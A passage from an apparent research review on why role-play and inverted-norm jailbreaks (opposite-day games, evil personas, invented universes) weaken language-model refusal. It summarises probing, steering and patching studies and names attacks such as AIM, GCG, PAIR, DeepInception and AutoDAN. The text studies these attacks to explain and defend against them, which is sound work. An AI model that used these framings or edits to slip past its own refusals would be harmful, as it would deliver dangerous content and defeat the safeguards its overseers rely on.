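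These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, tested on the same requests that supplied the vectors. Chowdhury and colleagues treat them as exploratory. They also ran the experiment in reverse by editing the plain contrast out of plain harmful requests, and the models then failed to refuse up to 96.8% of them. The strongest settings reversed the component instead of just removing it, so this isn't a pure ablation.

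When a framing has removed most of the contrast, the repair adds something close to the refusal direction, which can make a model refuse harmless requests too. In the worked example, the repair is (4, 2) − (0, 1) = (4, 1), whose cosine with the plain contrast is 0.98. The repair's success confirms that these activations control refusal, but it doesn't show that the model's recognition of harm is influencing its response again.

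Harmless requests provide a better test. If the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests inside the framing, undoing the framing's effect should bring back refusals mainly for the harmful ones. In a second set of experiments, which used prompts without a persona, the researchers measured how adding the scenario or the closing instructions shifted the average activation on harmful requests. They then reversed that shift on other requests, both harmful and harmless. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

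| Model | Undoing the scenario: harmful compliance | Undoing the scenario: harmless requests refused | Undoing the instructions: harmful compliance | Undoing the instructions: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 | +33.5 | −29.4 | +2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 | +87.4 | −33.1 | +34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −36.5 | +13.9 | −10.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 | +0.3 | −35.0 | +6.9 |

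In Gemma, undoing the scenario made the model refuse almost everything, so the edit acted as a general push towards refusal. Undoing the instructions in Llama or Qwen3 was far more selective. Llama refused 33.1 points more of the harmful requests but only 2.7 points more of the harmless ones, although the edit was identical for both. Something in the model must still have distinguished the two kinds of request, as the third view requires. The effect varied considerably around these averages, and in one combination of layer and framing, undoing the instructions made Llama slightly more compliant.

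It is also hard to judge how much the edits worsen replies to harmless requests, because the framings had already degraded many of those replies. Under the military briefing without its persona, about 82% of Gemma's replies to harmless requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After one of the scenario edits, the model refused all of these requests, yet the share of replies containing useful help rose from 9.3% to 43.4%, because a refusal can include a safe alternative.

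### A search for the components responsible

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the parts of the network behind these effects in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, under one framing, the security exercise. They used activation patching, copying the output of selected attention heads from a run without the scenario into a run of the same request with it. Patching three heads in a middle layer lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 points. For the closing instructions, the most influential component was an MLP five layers earlier, and patching it lowered compliance by 33.3 points. Randomly chosen heads had no comparable effect unless they included one of those three. The figures come from 258 requests set aside for the final test, but at least 230 had already appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided the search.

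Copying the three heads' outputs in the other direction, from the run with the scenario into the run without it, had a much weaker effect. It raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads alone do not determine whether the model complies.

The heads' function is also unclear. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs between prompts of these two types changed behaviour by 44 to 59 points. But copying between two differently worded instructions to analyse also changed it, by up to 25 points, so the heads respond to wording as well. The researchers then tested whether the MLP works through a group of heads two layers later, but holding those heads at their original values did not change the MLP's effect. The study therefore identifies components that influence refusal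 but not a circuit that connects them, and it leaves open whether they act through the contrast that refusal transfer measures.

Two parts of a single role-play prompt had their largest measured effects at different components, though most taxonomies would treat them as one technique. This hints that inverted-norm framings may not share a mechanism, since two whole framings could easily differ more than two parts of one prompt.

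### Games and worlds that reverse the norms

The four framings offer a professional reason for the request, and some also set ordinary rules aside. None is an opposite game or introduces an evil twin or a universe in which harm counts as good. The measurements therefore support the third view for role play in general, but we have to infer what it would predict for framings that reverse a norm outright.

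An opposite game that turns refusals into compliance seems to depend on the model recognising harm, because to give the opposite of its usual reply, the model has to register that it would usually refuse. If the game hid the harm, the model's usual reply would be to help, and the rule would then require it to refuse. Retention should therefore be high in such a game, at least if the model applies the rule and doesn't just treat the game as permission to say yes. The view does not cover harmless quiz questions, which contain no harm to recognise, but the equivalent claim would be that the model still registers the right answer and gives another.

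Evil-twin personas should also show high retention, because a villain who wants to do harm has to know which requests are harmful.

The case of an invented universe is less clear, because the prompt may change what counts as harmful. If the model only plays along, it should still separate harmful requests from their harmless counterparts as before, and retention should stay near 1. If it adopts the universe's ethics, retention should fall, reaching −1 if the reversal is complete. A drop could show up only if the description of the universe came before the request, since later text can't alter the request's activations.

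## Fourth view: the model's scale of true and good follows the local rule

On the fourth view, a model has a general scale that rates both statements and actions, with true statements and acceptable actions towards the high end and false statements and unacceptable actions towards the low end. An inverted-norm framing keeps the scale but changes what scores high on it. On opposite day, a false answer scores much as a true one normally would, and under an evil persona, a harmful task scores much as an acceptable one normally would.

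The other three views are consistent with some of this. A harmful request that scored as good might well weaken the refusal signal, and a new character might be what changes the scores. The model could also still recognise harm while rating it highly. Unlike the other views, the fourth predicts a reversal. If the framing reverses the scale, the AUROC of a truth probe trained on ordinary prompts should fall towards 0, rather than to about 0.5 as it would if the framing only obscured the difference between true and false inside the model.

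### One scale for true and good

Opposite day and an evil twin could share this mechanism only if the model evaluates truth and goodness on a common scale. The best evidence that it does comes from *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025). The researchers asked Qwen 2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. They then had it judge simple facts, such as whether "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet, and found a second direction the same way. When they projected the activations for the alphabet statements onto both directions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.995.

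Steering along the value direction also affected factual answers. When Lu, Song and Wang steered the model towards accepting the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it generated the argument that "i" comes before "h". In all eight models they tested, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, stronger steering made false arguments of this kind more likely.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions could be far apart and still give strongly correlated scores. If true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will do this. The model was also about to agree or disagree in both tasks, so the common direction might represent agreement. Lu, Song and Wang allow for this by calling it the Valence-Assent Axis, and in smaller models the direction followed the model's own answers more closely than the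 correct ones. A scale of agreement would fit the fourth view, since a local rule changes what the model should agree with, but Lu, Song and Wang didn't test any inverted-norm framings.

### Opposite day in Gemma 3 27B

Lampinen and colleagues did test one. They used yes/no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became true. This balanced the set, so a general bias towards "yes" couldn't be mistaken for knowledge. The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, with "Yes" and then "No" as the answer in its own turn of the conversation. They recorded its activations as it processed each answer, so they could see how it represented even answers it would never have given.

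In a conversation with nothing before the question, they trained a linear probe to separate true answers from false ones. The probe's weights define what they call a "factuality" direction. To summarise how well the direction separates the answers to a set of questions, they add up the differences in score:

margin = sum over questions of [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −3 on the question about sound, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the game changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A framing that shifted every score by the same amount would leave the margin unchanged, so a negative margin means that false answers now outscore true ones on balance.

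The researchers then measured the margin between true and false answers on new questions at each stage of the opposite-day script. The margin shrank substantially after the announcement alone and became negative after the two practice questions. An "ethics" direction, fitted to yes/no questions about ethics, reversed over the same script. Both directions also reversed in Qwen3 14B, though the results were noisier because that model was already less accurate. In Gemma, the reversal accompanied the collapse in accuracy.

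The fourth view predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that truth and ethics share a scale. The researchers fitted the two directions separately. The game's rule covers every query, including those about ethics, so two separate scales would both reverse if each followed the rule.

The practice questions may matter because of how truth is distributed in ordinary text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that tracks whether a passage is true or false can better predict the next sentence. After false sentences, the truth direction should pull the model away from the correct answer. When they intervened on this direction in Llama 3 8B, the correct answer did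 tend to become more likely, even after false sentences. They derived the idea from a simplified model, which they regard as a proof of concept. Their proposal explains why false examples would have an effect, but announcing the game also had an effect, before any false examples had appeared.

### What still reverses after refitting

Lampinen and colleagues were suspicious of their own "factuality" direction. Post-training encourages Gemma to answer truthfully, so in an ordinary conversation the true answer is also the prescribed answer, meaning the one that is correct under the local rule. A probe trained on such conversations could be tracking the prescribed answer rather than the true one. On opposite day the prescribed answer is the false one, so such a probe would reverse even if the model's representation of truth hadn't changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) develops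 this objection in detail.

They therefore fitted a new direction to a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day conversations, labelling the answers by whether they were actually true. The new direction separates true answers from false ones in both settings, so it can't just be following the game's rule. This counts against the strongest form of the fourth view, because no single direction would have worked in both settings if the game had flipped everything in the model that distinguishes the two. Gemma seems to have at least one representation that follows the rule and another that doesn't.

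The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written either of them, and the researchers simply replayed them as though it had. Basic scientific facts stayed on the correct side throughout, but answers to questions about the topic of the conversation changed sides. Gemma's accuracy changed in much the same way:

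| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

(The consciousness scores count it as correct to deny that the model has conscious experiences, which some people would dispute. The questions about chakras are less ambiguous.)

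Opposite day reverses basic facts because its rule applies to everything. The chakras conversation doesn't change the answer that sound can't cross a vacuum, because a believer in chakras accepts that too. If these conversations do change an evaluative scale, they change it one subject at a time, according to what the current speaker would accept.

All of these readings are taken after the answer has appeared, so they can't show that the reversal causes the model to answer differently. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma at the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, adding a particular direction pushed Gemma towards answering "yes". After the chakras conversation, adding the same direction pushed it towards "no" on questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation produced no such reversal. So in at least one case, the context reversed how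 later layers responded to the same change, which is a different process from a change in where answers fall along a direction.

### Playing a role and telling a story

Several experiments suggest that these changes depend on the part the model is playing. In one scripted conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious. Each time Gemma's side of the script switched positions, its representation of the relevant answers switched too. A lasting change in what the model represents as true would not have reversed with each switch.

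The shift was partly reversible. The researchers added a final turn to the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its behaviour and the model criticises its earlier replies. The answers about chakras then moved part of the way back towards the correct side. The margin for basic facts unexpectedly got worse, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. Gemma's representations changed in much the same way whether the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself or replayed one in which someone else had written the model's lines.

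Openly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. The user asked for a science-fiction story, the model's side of the conversation supplied one, and the user then asked related questions. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun changed Gemma's representations very little. A story about a language model that shares the tested model's name and becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation on the same theme. In a conversation, the model appears to have made the claims itself rather than written about a character who makes them.

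This difference matters for jailbreaks that use hypothetical worlds. A prompt that asks the model to describe an invented universe may barely affect its evaluations, while one that makes the model answer as an inhabitant could reverse them. But the questions came after the story had ended, when it would be natural for the model to return to its usual standards. Jailbreaks that use fiction usually ask for the harmful content inside the story, and these experiments don't measure what happens there. The experiments also used only two stories, which differed from the conversations in length, format and how openly they were fictional.

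Playing a role doesn't always change the representation of truth, either. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin, then measured how it represented claims that were believed at the time but are now known to be false. The model always identified itself as the historical figure, but the truth probe's reading hardly moved towards accepting the claims. Training that produced emergent misalignment moved it much further. The claims were in the user's turn, whereas the answers about chakras were in the model's own, but this doesn't seem to explain the different results, because moving the claims to the model's turn changed little. A description of a character may have less effect than several turns of speaking as one.

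### The preferences of an evil persona

So far the evidence concerns truth. To find out whether a persona can reverse a model's evaluation of harm, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, began with the choices that a model makes between tasks. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose to do. From choices among 6,000 tasks, they worked out a utility for each, a number that is higher for tasks that win more of their comparisons. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation x at the end of the user's message:

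predicted utility = w · x + b

The weights w form the "preference vector". On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The probe also scored true statements higher than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen, although its training labels came only from choices between tasks. This further supports a common scale of true and good.

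Gilg and colleagues then paired 500 harmful requests with benign requests on the same topics. They wrote a reply carrying out each request, placed it in the model's turn, and took the probe's score at the end. They repeated this under a prompt describing an evil character who enjoys cruelty. As a control, they trained a similar probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a passage into a list of numbers summarising its content. If the wording of the conversation were enough to explain a reversal, the encoder's probe should reverse too. The table shows the average score for harmful tasks minus the average for benign ones:

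| Source of the activations | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

With Gemma's activations, harmful tasks went from scoring well below benign ones to scoring above them. With the encoder, the gap between them narrowed but did not reverse, so the wording may explain some of the change in Gemma but probably not all of it. A different persona, an AI that believes it has experiences, also narrowed the gap in Gemma without reversing it.

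Even in Gemma, harmful tasks led benign ones by only about a quarter of the margin by which they had trailed, and only at the end of the scripted reply. At the end of the user's request, before any reply, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't reverse. In Qwen, it shrank without reversing at both positions. The end of the request matters more for explaining jailbreaks, because the model hasn't yet started to comply. By the end of a scripted reply, it has apparently been acting as a villain for some time.

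The same probe is the closest link between framings that reverse truth and framings that reverse what is allowed. When Gemma was told to be a compulsive liar, the gap between true and false statements went from +1.9 standard deviations to −1.84. A single direction therefore reversed on truth under one persona and on harm under another. But the encoder's probe also reversed on true and false statements under a direct instruction to lie, so the text alone may be enough to produce the reversal on truth. An opposite-day announcement is very similar to such an instruction, and Lampinen and colleagues didn't compare their results with a text encoder. Both groups studied Gemma 3 27B, so someone could test the preference probe on the opposite-day script.

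### How far characters share a scale

A model might represent each character's preferences separately, or use one representation for all of them. To test this, Gilg and colleagues applied the probe trained on the Assistant to activations from other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so if the probe could only reproduce the Assistant's preferences, its predictions should have had about the same correlation with the evil persona's utilities. Instead, the correlation was +0.243. In all 42 combinations of training on one of seven characters and testing on another, the probe's predictions had a higher correlation with the test character's utilities than the training character's utilities did.

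The sharing is far from complete. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. When the researchers trained probes on one persona and tested them on another's activations, leaving out the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona but only 0.43 with those of the test persona. The probes seem to pick up a common component and much that is specific to one character.

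Steering gave stronger results. Gilg and colleagues added the preference vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. As they moved from strong negative to strong positive steering, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Under six other personas, the average rose from about 5% to 95%. They could also make the evil persona choose a benign task over a harmful one, which it wouldn't do if the vector only made the model follow its character description more closely.

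Adding the same vector in open-ended conversation raised a judge model's average rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9 for the evil persona, but the Assistant's rating stayed at 1.02, the bottom of the scale. On the fourth view, the vector represents something like "good by the current character's standards", so strengthening it makes a villain keener on cruelty but not the Assistant, whose standards don't favor cruelty. A persona vector for evil, by contrast, makes an ordinary assistant's advice worse.

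Suppressed refusal could also explain the difference. In one example, Gemma was told to play a villain and asked what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, it declined the role and talked about empathy, but with steering it accepted the role and praised suffering. The vector may simply have made the model less likely to refuse the part. That would not make the Assistant evil, because its prompt contains no villain to play. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that steering suppressed the refusal in this example. Stronger steering also made the Assistant comply with 65% of harmful requests, up from none, so the vector clearly affects refusal. They argue that the change of persona comes first, because at a lower strength the evil persona complied with 95% of harmful requests and the Assistant with only 45%. But weaker refusal would produce that difference too if the evil persona's prompt demands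 cruelty and the Assistant's does not.

It is also unclear whether the model needs this direction. Ablating it left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, while ablating random directions changed more of them. Other directions may carry the same information, as Jiang found in smaller models. In Qwen, the vector predicted choices very well, but adding it hardly affected them. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 one way and 0.05 the other. A probe did transfer to characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B, so training doesn't always prevent sharing.

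### When models can't follow a reversed rule

A local rule can change a model's evaluations only if the model manages to apply the rule, and this is a skill that even very capable models can lack. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked models to solve school maths problems as a pupil who is bad at maths. The instructions described the pupil's difficulties in detail and asked for realistic mistakes. In a second version, the model reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the pupil better. These are some of the accuracies:

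| Model | No persona | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, wrote in the style of a struggling pupil but still reached the right answer. It often made a mistake and then corrected it, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for checking its work. The character changed how o1 reasoned but not the standard its final answer met. If an evil-twin prompt can work the same way, a model might take on a villain's voice while keeping the Assistant's evaluations. Senthil Kumar and colleagues didn't look inside the models, so they can't say whether the models kept the Assistant's evaluations while playing the pupil.

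Newer models still have this problem. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), models took a reading test as typical Norwegian ten- and eleven-year-olds. Real pupils averaged 68.7%, but the simulated pupils' scores rose towards 98% as the models became more advanced. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash were among the most capable. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave seven models of 4 to 120 billion parameters a specific misconception to maintain, but they dropped it at any hint of correction and worked out the real answer. Training the models to update selectively helped much more than prompting did. The difficulty extends beyond giving wrong answers. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) found that models often fail to follow instructions, such as a ban on bullet points, that go against the conventions of their training.

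These tasks are harder than opposite day in one respect, because the model has to choose a believable mistake from the many a weak pupil could make. On a yes/no question, opposite day leaves only one possible answer, which the model can find by reversing the true one. The instruction to do badly is also vaguer than a rule of opposites. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) told small models to underperform on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 10%. Their accuracy fell, but never significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. They had started to favour certain answer positions instead of identifying the right answer and avoiding it. By contrast, Gemma's score on opposite day was far below chance.

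The same issue makes the effect of model size hard to interpret. Lampinen and colleagues replayed the consciousness and chakras conversations to smaller versions of Gemma 3. The reversals in the 12-billion-parameter model were similar to those in the 27-billion one but somewhat weaker, and the 4-billion model showed little reliable change. Larger models may adapt their representations more readily, or the smallest may be worse at using a long conversation, and the researchers couldn't separate these explanations. A probe that fails to reverse in a small model therefore counts against the fourth view only if the model was following the rule.

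## Fifth view: the framings share no single mechanism

On the fifth view, opposite-day games, evil twins and invented universes are alike only in how people write them. Each gets past refusal in its own way, so no single internal change explains them all.

One argument for this view is that a weaker refusal signal across successful jailbreaks could result from selection rather than a shared mechanism. People try many prompts and keep the ones that work, so the prompts they keep will all make refusal less likely in some way. Refusing also takes several steps. The model has to register that a request is harmful, treat declining as the right response for whoever is speaking, and then write the refusal. A prompt only has to disrupt one of these steps, and there is no obvious reason why a rule of opposites, a villain and a universe with other ethics should all disrupt the same one.

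### Predicting which attacks succeed

The main experimental evidence comes from Kirch and colleagues. Their dataset of 10,800 prompts contains each harmful request in plain form and inside every attack. The attacks include AIM, Evil Confidant, encodings, requests for a Wikipedia article and instructions to begin with an agreeable phrase. For each of five models, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and trained probes to predict whether the model would give a harmful answer. Every request is harmful, so the probes have to separate attacks that work from attacks that fail, rather than harmful requests from harmless ones.

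Some of the probes were linear and others were small neural networks, which can detect patterns that linear probes miss. For example, if an attack succeeded only when exactly one of two features was present, no linear probe could separate the successes from the failures. On a balanced set of successes and failures, the probes were over 80% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

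Those tests used attacks that the probes had been trained on. Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Both the linear probes and the neural networks had this problem. On Mistral, however, every kind of probe transferred consistently better. Kirch and colleagues describe Mistral as lacking explicit safety training, so attacks on it may have less to overcome and may therefore differ less from one another.

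To test whether the models use what the probes had found, the researchers changed the activations in a middle layer while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. For a linear probe, they added its weights to the activations or subtracted them. For a neural network probe, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction moved towards success or failure. Interventions based on a network with one hidden layer worked best. They nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers in one direction, and in the other they reduced it by more than a simple round of safety training on the same data did. The researchers kept only settings that left MMLU scores roughly unchanged.

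So the probes pick up features that influence compliance. But this result fits a shared mechanism at least as well as separate ones, because probes trained mostly on attacks also changed how the models answered requests without an attack. A feature that mattered only under AIM shouldn't have done that. The training set also included such requests, though, so a probe might have learned something separate about them. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features, but acknowledge that universal features might exist which their probes can't detect.

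### Different effects on refusal and agreement

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), revised in 2026 as *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), compared seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. In each model, the study looked for the attention heads that most promote refusal words on harmful requests and agreement words on safe ones. In Llama 2 7B, one head stood out for each role. The study scaled the refusal head's output to 1 on ordinary harmful requests and the agreement head's output to 1 on ordinary safe ones. The last column below is agreement minus refusal.

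| Prompt, on Llama 2 7B | Agreement head | Refusal head | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 | −1.02 |
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 0.98 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside a task such as filling in a table) | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
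| CodeChameleon (request as code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.02 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| GPTFuzzer (evolved prompts) | 0.07 | 0.28 | −0.21 |

GCG and PAIR raised agreement to nearly its normal level for safe requests but did not change refusal. GPTFuzzer reduced refusal but produced little agreement, while DeepInception raised agreement and reduced refusal. Measuring only the refusal head would have missed the effect of GCG and PAIR.

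The study's closest comparison between a hypothetical world and a persona is DeepInception versus AutoDAN. AutoDAN evolves existing jailbreak prompts, and the example in Kirch and colleagues' dataset describes a developer-mode character. The two attacks left very different traces in Llama 2 7B, but they also differ in length, wording and how they set the task, and any of these could be responsible.

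He and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the sceptic, arguing that jailbreaks follow a general pattern of strengthening agreement and weakening refusal. The GCG and PAIR figures don't fit the claim about refusal, but the last column supports a weaker claim, that every attack moved the balance towards agreement, by between 0.28 and 1.92. Across the five models, a similar measure of this balance correlated at 0.64 to 0.79 with how safe the prompt looked to a separate probe. The earlier version also suggests that attacks within one category have similar mechanisms, so games could resemble other games without resembling personas.

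The scores for a single attack also vary between models. Under DeepInception, the refusal head scored about 0.1 in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B but 0.70 to 0.76 in the other three models. This could mean the same fiction works differently in different models, or that one head is a poor measure of refusal. In Llama 3 8B, even ordinary safe requests scored 0.56.

Two attacks could also look like two mechanisms because they weaken the same signal at different moments. In some successful attacks, the model refused first and then complied. He et al. tracked one such AutoDAN reply and found that the refusal head was strongly active during the opening words and then faded. A measurement taken before the reply would show refusal still working, although the attack was about to succeed.

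### A weaker refusal signal without reversed norms

Even if every inverted-norm framing weakened the refusal signal, the sceptic could still ask whether prompts that reverse nothing also weaken it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) provide a control in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question in two forms, one with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and one with no options.

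The multiple-choice prompt does not present falsehood as correct or harm as acceptable, but Llama almost never refused it, even for questions that it refused in at least six of ten attempts without options. For those questions, the cosine between the layer 11 activation and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 without options, but only 0.035 to 0.038 with them. It was about 0.03 for harmless prompts and about 0.34 for a reference set of harmful prompts.

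One of the two forms also had options and a system prompt that cast the model as an exam assistant, so the letter was not the only difference between them. A second experiment therefore kept the options and varied the instructions. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that its first word was typical of a refusal was about 0.5 with the options alone. Demanding a letter cut this to about 0.05, whether the demand appeared in the system prompt or the user's message, and three wordings gave similar results. When the instructions described the task as a multiple-choice question but did not demand a letter, the probability was roughly 0.34 to 0.52.

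This second experiment isolates the demand for a letter, but it measures only the first word of the reply. An instruction to answer A, B, C or D will make any other opening less likely, even if the model's tendency to refuse hasn't changed. The drop along the refusal direction is better evidence of an internal change, but it comes from the comparison that changed several things at once. The study therefore shows that an exam format can weaken the signal, but not that the demand for a letter does so by itself.

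Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of a refusal-like opening in Llama rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads had almost no effect. But those ten heads are in layers 24 to 31, so they can't have caused the weak refusal signal already present at layer 11. The ablation mostly tests what happens once the signal is low. A simpler explanation is that the model treats naming an option as less dangerous than explaining the answer. In Qwen, the difference along the refusal direction was small and noisy, and disabling the heads didn't bring refusal back.

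If an exam question also produces a weak refusal signal, then a weak signal isn't specific to inverted norms, whatever its cause. The framings might still share a mechanism, but it would have to be either more specific than this drop or shared with ordinary formatting.

### Why a probe might fail to transfer

Kirch and colleagues' held-out test is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than its accuracy figures suggest. A probe can predict whether familiar attacks will succeed just by identifying which attack was used. If one attack succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, a probe that does only this will be right 90% of the time, but it will have no basis for predicting whether a third attack will succeed. Its failure on the third attack would reflect what the probe had learned and would be little evidence of how the attacks work.

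Accuracy also depends on a threshold. Suppose a probe predicts success for any score above 0, and a new attack raises every score by 5. The probe may then predict success for every prompt, and if the attack works on only 35% of them, the probe's accuracy will be 35%. Yet it could still rank every success above every failure, with an AUROC of 1. Accuracy can therefore fall below the guessing rate even if the feature transfers perfectly, and reporting the AUROC on each held-out attack would make the test more informative.

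Probes for related tasks have failed for similar reasons. *False Sense of Security* (2025) finds that probes for malicious requests rely largely on instruction-like phrasing and trigger words. When one set of prompts was stripped of its malicious meaning but kept its structure, a probe on Gemma 3 4B still flagged most of them as malicious, and its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 24.4%. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tests probes for hidden instructions in the material that an AI agent reads. Its standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the usual evaluation, but 0.87 when each attack was compared with a clean version of the same conversation. Training on matched examples raised this to 0.98 in applications that the probes had seen. The relevant information was already present in the model, but the first training set didn't require the probe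 to use it.

Some defences do transfer between attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that adjusts a small set of attention heads. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% when its training also included human-written jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes. It still let through 98.52% of benign requests. Ball and colleagues also found that a vector from one type of jailbreak works against others. Together, these results suggest that many attacks share something near the point of refusal.

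They could share that and still differ earlier. Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, propose a simple model in which a request determines the considerations for and against answering, and its framing determines how much each one counts. The model complies if

weights(framing) · considerations(request) > threshold

Suppose a request scores −4 for harm, 2 for following instructions and 2 for staying in character, and the model refuses when the weighted total is below 0. Asked plainly, the request has weights of (1, 1, 0) and a total of −2, so the model refuses. An opposite game might triple the weight on instructions, giving (1, 3, 0). An evil twin might add weight on character, giving (1, 1, 2), and an invented universe might remove the weight on harm, giving (0, 1, 0). All three totals are 2, so the model complies. A probe that read the total would transfer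 perfectly between the framings, while one that read the weights could fail completely. Farzam and colleagues assume this decision rule rather than finding it inside a model, but it shows how the framings could differ in their weights, as the sceptic claims, and still share a mechanism at the total, as the defender claims.

### A matched comparison

No study discussed so far frames the same requests with a game, a persona and a hypothetical world, then compares the effects inside a model. Most of the design for such a study can come from existing work. Farzam and colleagues built pairs of prompts that keep the request fixed and vary the framing, and pairs that keep the framing fixed and vary the request. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart and tests every combination of a prompt's parts, which matters because those parts interact.

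For the three-way comparison, the parts would be a rule of opposites, an evil twin and a universe with reversed ethics. Each would come before the request, have about the same length and ask for an answer in the same format, since format alone can affect refusal. Each would also need a counterpart that reverses nothing, such as a rhyming game, a friendly sailor and a universe with different gravity. The effect of the reversal would then be

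d = mean(activations with the reversal) − mean(activations with the counterpart)

computed over the same requests. The main comparison would use requests that the model refuses in plain form and under the counterparts but answers under all three reversals. Otherwise a difference between framings might only mean that they had succeeded on different requests.

The table shows the results each position predicts. The first column gives the predictions if the framings share a single mechanism, and the second gives them if they don't. The third covers a compromise in which the framings converge only near the end.

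| Test | One shared mechanism | No shared mechanism | Shared late step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for success on two types of framing and test it on the third | High AUROC | AUROC near 0.5 | High AUROC in later layers only |
| Subtract the game's d under the persona or in the universe | Refusal returns wherever this also works on the game | Refusal doesn't return | Refusal returns in later layers only |
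| Patch components one at a time | The same ones matter | Different ones matter | Different early components, the same late ones |

In the second test, the model should also keep answering the harmless twins. If it doesn't, the edit may only have made it more likely to refuse in general.

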